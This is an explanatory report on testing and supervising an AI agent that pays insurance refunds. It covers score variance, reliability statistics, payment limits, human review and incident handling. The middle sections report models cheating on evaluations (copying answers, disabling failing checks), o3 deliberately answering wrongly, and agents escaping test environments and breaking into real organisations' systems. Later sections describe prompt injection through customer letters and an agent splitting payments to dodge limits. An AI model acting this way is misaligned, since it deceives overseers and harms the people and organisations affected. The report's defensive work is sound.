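Most comparisons of harnesses use only one run of each, though, and an agent's score varies between runs even with the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

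Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular programming harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

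The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two.

The harness often affected cost more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code showed no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with OpenCode's 7,000. Vats and Golev (2026) found the same pattern in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

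Some of the bigger published gaps in scores probably reflect how well testers connected the harness to the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

These are all programming tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran a small experiment on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and found that GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points across four harnesses. That gap is four tasks out of 15, each attempted once, and chance alone could account for about two of them. How well model rankings hold from one harness to another depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports agreement of 0.85 (1 is perfect) on a test of reproducing research results, but only 0.15 on a web-browsing test, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

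The insurer should therefore test each candidate model in the harness it will use. If a different harness gets a better score, the insurer should rerun the test with the old one before paying for the new one.

### Memory, time and tokens

The computer that runs a test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the memory and processing power available. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict limits.

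Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks. Success hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more than that, the agent could solve tasks by methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers document and match their set-ups. A refund agent needs little memory, but if the insurer's test copy of the policy database is slow and lookups time out, the score will partly depend on the database's speed.

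The number of tokens an agent may use can have a larger effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models with a far higher token limit than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
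| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The programming tests gained little because testers already allow large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens did raise programming scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

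These gains may not carry over to an insurer's refund agent. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and, on all but HealthBench, counted the task as solved if any of them was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could achieve, but a refund agent gets only one attempt at each payment. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) even found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

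A token budget that is too small affects the longest tasks most. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. The insurer can run a few dozen of its harder cases at three budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

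### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will complete eight independent runs in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The average success rate doesn't show this, or the kinds of failures an insurer will have to deal with.

Two agents can both average 90% but fail in different ways. Agent A has a 90% chance of getting any letter right. Agent B always gets nine kinds of letter right and always fails on the tenth. If each agent handles the same letter eight times, A gets all eight right for 43% of letters and B for 90%. B is much easier to manage, because the insurer can send the tenth kind of letter to a clerk. Testers call this all-correct rate pass^8. It is easy to confuse with pass@8, which is the chance of at least one success in eight tries. A's pass@8 is nearly 100%, but that measure is useless for judging refunds.

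Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mehta in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% on eight in a row. If the agent had had the same 60% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 1.7% of them, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

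Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to measure all this, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and turned them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistant work.

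| Property | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes varied in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
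| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Recent models' confidence matched their average success better, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which tasks had gone wrong |
| Safety | Had a model judge look for broken rules and grade the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

Consistency of outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. Agent B scores 1, the maximum, and Agent A scores 0.64. With only five runs, scores tend to be slightly too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2.

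Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved modestly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The size of that gap depends on how the researchers weighted their measures. They used one harness per benchmark and only 26 τ-bench tasks, and suppliers have since replaced the newest models in the study. The finding about refunds is harder for the insurer to dismiss, because it held for every model tested.

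Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the great damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and badly in the other 1%. The insurer should likewise keep wrong payments out of its overall score. It can also copy the rewording test cheaply. A clerk can write a second version of 50 letters, replacing "I want to cancel" with "please end my cover", and the insurer can then check that the refunds stay the same.

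### What 300 clean refunds prove

Suppose the agent handles 300 different letters and makes no wrong refund. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening solves

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about −ln(0.05)/300 ≈ 3/300, or 1%. In general, after *n* clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*.

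If the insurer pays 20,000 refunds a year, 300 tests without an error are compatible with up to about 200 wrong refunds a year, or 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without an error.

Repeated runs on the same letters add much less information than runs on new ones. If the insurer tests 100 letters three times each, and the agent's mistakes depend mostly on the letter, the limit is closer to 3%. The limit also counts a refund that is $3 too high the same as one that is $30,000 too high.

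An insurer that requires 300 clean runs will also reject some good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, or 20 wrong refunds a year, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 runs. After one mistake, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1.6%. Once the fault is corrected, the insurer needs 300 clean runs on new letters to bring that limit back to 1%. Since no affordable test can prove that large wrong payments won't happen, the insurer also needs a cap on payments that is enforced outside the model.

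### Passing without doing the task

A good test result proves little if the agent found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes what Hamin and Edelman found in old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

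In *solution contamination*, the agent gets hold of the answer during the test. GPT-5 searched the internet for published walkthroughs of hacking puzzles and copied the secret strings it was supposed to discover. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic marker without doing the work. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, but it disabled the check instead. In another test, models had to take a server down by exploiting a particular flaw, but some flooded it with data.

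Models cheated successfully in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on most of these tests, but in 4.8% of runs on the test with the server. These are minimum figures for older models, and CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common.

More recent figures from programming tests are far higher. Liu and Han first ran their experiment with internet access, and 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs downloaded the published fix. They discarded those runs and cut the connection. Cursor, which sells a programming agent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but its own model's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

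AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of AISI's hacking tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear sign that more capable models cheat more often, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

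How evaluators count cheating can affect the result more than anything else in the test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR counted cheating as failure, the model could complete tasks that take a person 11.3 hours half of the time. The task length rose to 71 hours when METR left out the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

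The insurer's test has an obvious loophole of this kind. Its letters are from last year, so the customer's record may already show the refund a clerk paid, and the agent could just copy it. The insurer should restore each record to how it looked on the day the letter arrived, and keep the expected amounts where the agent's tools can't reach them. If the marking program only checks that the case is closed as "refunded", the agent can also pass the test without paying anyone.

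### Reading the logs

Testers usually discover such shortcuts by reading the log, the full record of what the agent received, did and produced. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a score is not credible without this check, because an agent can pass or fail for the wrong reason. In the logs they reviewed, some agents had charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

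Evaluators can also use logs to find scores that are too low. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in the airline part of τ-bench had lowered the agents' measured rate of success on five runs in a row to just over half its true value.

Reading thousands of long evaluation logs by hand is impractical, so CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having language models search them for cheating and people check what the models flag. CAISI started with model reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, and refined their instructions as people sorted real cheating from false alarms. The model reviewers were more accurate when they were given the intended solution, examples of what did and didn't count as cheating, and whether the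 run had passed. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several model reviewers, because individual ones sometimes made mistakes.

For 300 refunds, the insurer could have a model review every log and a clerk read every log it flags, plus 30 it doesn't. If those 30 are clean, up to about 10% of the unflagged logs could still contain cheating, by the rule of three. The sample mainly helps the insurer notice when the model is missing something common.

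Evaluators can't rely only on asking an agent whether it cheated. The models AISI tested said their own cheating was wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Models sometimes appear to cheat because the tester wrote a bad rule. CAISI had told models to use only the information provided, but it thought they could reasonably download a program's source code, as a human researcher would. It rewrote the rule to allow the source code and forbid published attacks. The insurer's rule might let the agent read any policy document but no record of earlier refunds. Testers need to enforce a rule like this by blocking access or failing any run that breaks it. Otherwise, the agents that ignore it will score highest.

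### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave differently in a test than in real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that doing too well on physics questions would be penalised, so it should deliberately answer some wrongly. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly.

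These cases show that models can notice a test and that this can affect their answers. The insurer still can't tell from them how often this would happen with refunds, or how much difference it would make. A model may also have noticed the test even if its log never mentions testing, since models leave a lot out of their written reasoning.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell, before release, whether such a model had really improved.

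Bad results are still informative. If the agent pays a wrong refund in a realistic test, the insurer knows it can make that mistake. Completing a hard case without cheating also shows that the agent can do the case. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the 1% limit from 300 clean runs holds only if the agent takes the same care with real customers.

The insurer can partly test that assumption by running the same 300 letters twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User 17", and once with realistic names and account numbers. If the agent makes more mistakes in the realistic version, the signs affect its behaviour. If the results are the same, it may be ignoring the signs or recognising the test both times. A stronger check is to let the agent work on today's letters while clerks continue to pay the refunds. The payment tool accepts and records the agent's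 instructions but sends no money. Because the letters and customers are real, the agent sees few signs of a test, as long as the tool responds as usual.

### What agent tests cost

Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard took 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. A harder test can cost far more. *AutoformBench* (2026), which asks agents to write advanced mathematics in a form a computer can check, cost $125,606 for 3,069 runs, or about $41 each. Failed runs accounted for 61.8% of that total. They cost about $57 each, twice as much as successful runs, so tests that are hard enough to be informative are also the most expensive.

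Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models multiplies by 3 to 18 each year. A $40,000 exercise would then cost between $120,000 and $720,000 a year later, which is too wide a range to budget for. The estimate applies only to frontier models. Across models in general, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmarking costs have stayed level or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance has dropped sharply. Suppliers keep releasing models that use more tokens, and testers keep choosing harder tasks.

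Refunds are cheap to test by comparison. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that do construction companies' finance work, has 40 tasks and runs each five times. At Anthropic's list prices, all 200 runs would cost about $57 on Claude Opus 4.8, or less than 30 cents each. At 30 cents a run, testing the insurer's 300 refunds would cost $90, and testing 3,000 would cost $900. Two clerks would need about 1,000 hours between them to agree the correct outcomes for 3,000 letters, so their time will limit the size of the test long before the price of tokens does.

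Testing in stages saves some of that time:

1. Run 20 letters and read every log. Most early failures will come from broken tools, unclear rules or bad marking.
2. Run 60 fresh letters on each candidate and drop any that makes a wrong refund. An agent with a 5% error rate has only about a 5% chance of getting through, though one with a 1% rate will pass more than half the time.
3. Run another 240 letters on the best survivor. If nothing has changed since the second stage, the two together make 300.
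4. Let the agent work on live letters with the payments switched off, as described above.

The insurer should decide beforehand when each stage ends, because stopping as soon as a score looks good favours lucky agents. AISI offers a free tool, optstop, for larger evaluations. According to AISI, it keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

### One long task or many short ones

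Short tests give the agent a clean record for each customer letter, so they can't reveal mistakes that build up across letters. Suppose a customer cancels by letter, hears nothing for a week and writes again. An agent that handles each letter correctly when tested separately may pay the refund twice.

To find such mistakes, the insurer could simulate a whole month at the refund desk. Customers would reply, the bank would reject a payment, and the policy terms would change halfway through. At the end, a clerk would reconcile the ledger and read the log. The insurer might learn more about whether the agent can do the job from this one run than from another 300 separate letters. It couldn't estimate an error rate from the run, though, because one early mistake may affect everything after it, so the whole month is close to a single observation.

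AISI uses a long task called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI divides the task into 32 steps and records how many the agent completes, so a failed run still shows how far the agent got. The insurer could also score each week of its simulated month.

An *open-world evaluation* adds more realism by giving an agent a long task in a real setting, with real websites or people and no complete answer key. It suits questions about whether an agent can do something at all. One success, confirmed in the log, is enough to show that it can, but one failure may be due to the budget, the harness or bad luck. The insurer needs to know how often refunds go wrong, so most of its evidence has to come from many separate letters. It should run the long test only on the finalist, before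 that agent handles real money.

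## Limiting what the system can do and supervising it

Even if the agent handles 300 test refunds without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, and the tests don't cover customers who try to trick it. The insurer therefore needs controls that limit the damage when the agent gets something wrong. These controls differ in how much they rely on the model. For example, a $500 payment limit holds whatever the model requests if the payment service enforces it, but if the limit is only written in the prompt, it depends on the model following the instruction.

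### Six kinds of control

The table starts with the controls that depend least on the model's behaviour.

| Control | What it stops | How it fails | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights and spending limits | Opening records, using tools or paying sums outside the limits | Somebody grants too much access, or leaves a second route to the same money | The limits still hold, if nobody widened them for the new model |
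| Isolation and network allowlists | Contact with any computer that isn't on an approved list | Somebody sets it up wrongly, or the isolating software has a flaw | Test again, because a more capable model may find a gap the old one missed |
| Checks by ordinary code | Anything that breaks a rule a program can test | Nobody thought of the rule, or the records are wrong | The rules still hold, but check that they can read the new model's output |
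| Human approval | Mistakes a person can see from the papers provided | The reviewer is rushed, or trusts the system too much | Measure the reviewers again, because the mistakes will be different |
| Model-based filters | Many familiar attacks and bad replies | They miss unfamiliar ones and block some harmless letters | Test again |
| Instructions in the prompt | Misunderstandings about the task | The model misreads or disregards them | Test everything again |

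A control near the bottom of the table can be as useful as one near the top. Good instructions cost almost nothing and prevent most everyday mistakes, while a spending limit can't stop a $180 refund that should have been $120. But where a mistake would be unacceptable, the insurer should use a control as high in the table as possible.

If the payment tool takes only a policy number and an amount from the agent, and looks up the account from which the customer paid, the agent can't send money anywhere else. If the tool also took the bank account from the agent, the insurer would have to trust the agent to supply the right one. For each letter, the harness can give the agent a temporary key to that customer's record, so that it can't access other customers' records. The agent's computer needs to reach only the model supplier, the policy database, the payment tool and the letter printer, so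 the network can block everything else.

Ordinary code can then check, for each refund, that the total refunded on the policy does not exceed the premium paid and that the policy has a cancellation date. It can also send any second refund within 30 days to a clerk, to prevent double refunds to customers who write twice.

Several controls help most when they fail for different reasons. If a filter misses 10% of bad payments and a clerk misses 30%, only 3% get past both, provided the misses are independent. If persuasive letters cause both to miss the same payments, up to 10% get through.

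### Agents that left their test environments

In summer 2026, several AI developers learned how their own controls fail. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to get the test answers. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue and described what it did as cheating.

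Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

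The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents, but they show that the same instruction can have different results with different models.

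AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counts 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents combined. The figures of nine in 43 and one in 23,500 are not comparable, because the tests differed in their internet access and the two reviews counted different things.

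Google and Meta also reported escapes (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). That total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies.

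An insurer's refund agent has a much more routine job than these models had, and it would normally run with the supplier's safeguards on. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. If the insurer wants its agent to prepare a refund and wait, it should not give the agent the key that releases the payment.

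Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is no substitute for limiting and supervising it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other suppliers' models, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

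Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a program now looks for attempts to leave the environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation. It asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" can turn out to be false.

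Its advice to confirm that every task can be completed is also useful outside testing. Agents that can't finish a task often look for a workaround. If the insurer's agent has a $3,000 refund to pay, a $500 limit and no way to ask for help, it may try six payments of $500. The insurer should give the agent a button that passes the letter to a clerk, and make the payment tool apply the limit to the total refunds on a policy.

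### Instructions hidden in the post

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model will read as part of its work. A customer's letter might include a sentence telling the model to refund five years of premiums. The instruction could also be in an attachment or a web page that the model opens, so the customer may not have written it.

The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's letter as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the letter as data and train the model to ignore commands in it, but the model can still follow them.

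For this reason Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but the NCSC considers language models "inherently confusable". It advises reducing the risk and the impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes its warning that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

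Experiments have also shown that determined attackers can defeat filters and similar defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

A filter's average success rate is also a poor guide to safety against an attacker who can keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 letters has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A new supplier or a better filter may lower that figure, but the insurer can't control how many letters the attacker sends.

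The insurer can limit how much a successful attack is worth. With the payment tool described above, a tricked agent can send money only to the account that paid the premium, and no more than the customer paid in. An attacker would have to buy a policy and could at best get that money back. The same approach protects other customers' data, since an agent that can open only one record and send messages only to the address on that record can leak little. The filter is still worth having because it stops careless attempts and alerts the insurer to attacks.

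Official guidance is moving in this direction too. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, which covers managing the consequences of an attack as well as preventing it. Comments are open until 18 December.

### What a human reviewer catches

Many organisations would respond to all this by having a person approve everything. Experiments with people who check or use a computer's suggestions cast some doubt on that safeguard, though human reviewers do have advantages. The insurer's clerks know more about cancellations than most software does, and they can notice that a letter is odd in a way no rule covers.

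In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

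The system in that experiment was wrong far more often than a useful refund agent would be, and rarer errors may be harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. In a later experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, much of this effect disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer. This is a good reason to let clerks take back an approval before the money is sent.

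If clerks behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, a more accurate agent would still be an improvement. If the agent made errors in 10% of refunds and clerks missed 16% of those errors, 1.6% of refunds would go out with errors. If the agent made errors in 1% of refunds and clerks missed 30% of them, 0.3% would. The insurer would be mistaken only if it assumed that clerks would catch the same share of errors as before.

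People also do worse with AI when its answer is wrong but convincing. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and one task was a business case chosen because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants working without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 60–70% for those who used it. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so their mistakes are rarer but probably no less convincing.

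*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they weren't.

A reviewer can make things worse. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 refunds wrong. A clerk corrects 14 of those but also wrongly changes 3% of the 980 that were right, which creates 29 new mistakes and raises the total from 20 to 35. A simple remedy is to have a second clerk check each change before it takes effect.

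How the system presents the suggestion also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so the insurer can expect complaints from its clerks.

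None of these experiments involved insurance clerks, and most used older or simulated systems, so the insurer should measure its own reviewers. It can add drafts with known mistakes to the approval queue and use code to block any payment on them. If clerks catch 14 of 20 planted mistakes, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 48% to 85%. That interval is too wide to tell a decent reviewer from a poor one, but it rules out the claim that review catches nearly everything. Planting mistakes also makes errors more common in the queue, which may help clerks stay alert.

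Review is most likely to work when the clerk is better at the decision than the agent, has the letter and policy record to hand, and works out the refund before seeing the agent's figure. That takes about ten minutes a letter. The insurer can do this for a few refunds a day, but doing it for all 80 would take 13 hours of clerks' time and leave little reason to use the agent.

### Setting limits on the refund tool

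The insurer issues 20,000 refunds a year, or about 80 per working day. Suppose 76 of them are for $500 or less and average $130, while the other four average $1,500. Refunds on a normal day then total about $16,000. On last year's busiest day, they totaled $22,000.

| Limit | Setting | When the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid without approval | $500 per policy | A clerk works out the refund and approves or rejects it |
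| Any refund through the tool | $5,000 | A clerk pays it through the insurer's normal process |
| All refunds in any 24 hours | $25,000 | The tool stops until a manager restarts it |
| Total refunds on one policy | The premium paid | The tool rejects the payment |

The 24-hour limit is above last year's busiest day, so it should rarely interrupt honest work. Let *D* be this limit and *T* the number of hours before somebody stops a faulty agent. The most the tool can pay out in that time, including correct refunds, is

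*D* × ⌈*T*/24⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a fault starts on Friday at nine and nobody looks at the ledger until Monday at nine, the limit is $75,000. If the fault is fast enough to hit the 24-hour limit, the tool stops and the loss is at most $25,000. The model's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the insurer can replace the model without recalculating the worst case.

Without the 24-hour limit, the $500 per-payment cap would do little to limit losses from a fast fault. A tool that can make one payment a second could pay out $1.8 million in an hour. If the limit reset at midnight instead of covering any 24-hour period, an agent could spend two days' allowance within a few minutes, just before and after midnight.

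These figures hold only if the agent can't change the limits or reach the bank by another route. The payment service has to keep a single running total and add each refund to it before sending the money, or two copies of the agent working at once could both spend the last $500. A programmer should test this by trying to break each limit directly, without using a model.

The limits also don't prevent refunds that are too small or letters that give a customer the wrong end date. A customer who wrongly believes a car is still insured could lose far more than $25,000 in an accident. Small overpayments can also add up while staying far below the limit in any 24 hours. An agent that overpays one refund in fifty by $60 would cost $24,000 a year, nearly as much as the 24-hour limit.

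### Checking letters after they have gone out

To find those mistakes, a clerk can check a random 40 of the roughly 400 refund letters sent each week, along with the payments. This takes a little under seven hours. The sample should include refunds that clerks have approved and refunds the agent was confident about.

The insurer also needs to decide how many mistakes in a week's sample should stop the tool. The table gives the chance that each rule stops it in a given week.

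| True error rate | Stop after one wrong letter | Stop after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 2% |
| 2% | 55% | 19% |
| 5% | 87% | 60% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% |

If the insurer accepts an error rate of 0.5%, stopping after one mistake would halt the tool about nine times a year even if the error rate never rose. Stopping after two would cause about one such halt a year, but would usually miss a rise to 2% in any one week. A sensible compromise is to stop at once for a serious mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, and after two less serious ones. Detecting a slow decline in quality requires an alarm that combines results from many weeks.

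### Stopping, investigating and restarting

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. They cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", the US government's current name for it.

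The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents. Some of the advice, such as watching for ways an agent could copy a model's trained network, has little relevance to an insurer renting a model. Most of the technical measures apply directly. An agent should have only the access it needs for its task, a principle known as *least privilege*, and should reach the network through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist where possible. The organisation should be able to block or end the agent's activity quickly, and should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

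The document defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed, such as unauthorised financial transactions, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A *near-miss* is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

By this definition, splitting a $3,000 refund to avoid approval is a control incident, or a near-miss if the payment tool rejects the split payments. A refund that is $3 too high because of bad arithmetic hardly counts as one. A refund caused by instructions hidden in a letter falls outside the definition, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. That distinction helps researchers who study why agents misbehave, but the insurer loses the same money either way, so it should keep all these events in one log.

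The agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity but list the scoring system itself as future work, so the insurer has to write its own.

| Severity | Example at the insurer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The tool rejects a payment above the agent's limit | A clerk reads the log that day |
| Medium | A customer receives the wrong amount | Correct it and look for similar cases |
| High | The agent gets round an approval or pays the wrong account | Stop all payments and investigate |
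| Critical | Many customers lose money, or their data leaves the insurer | Stop the whole assistant and contact those affected |

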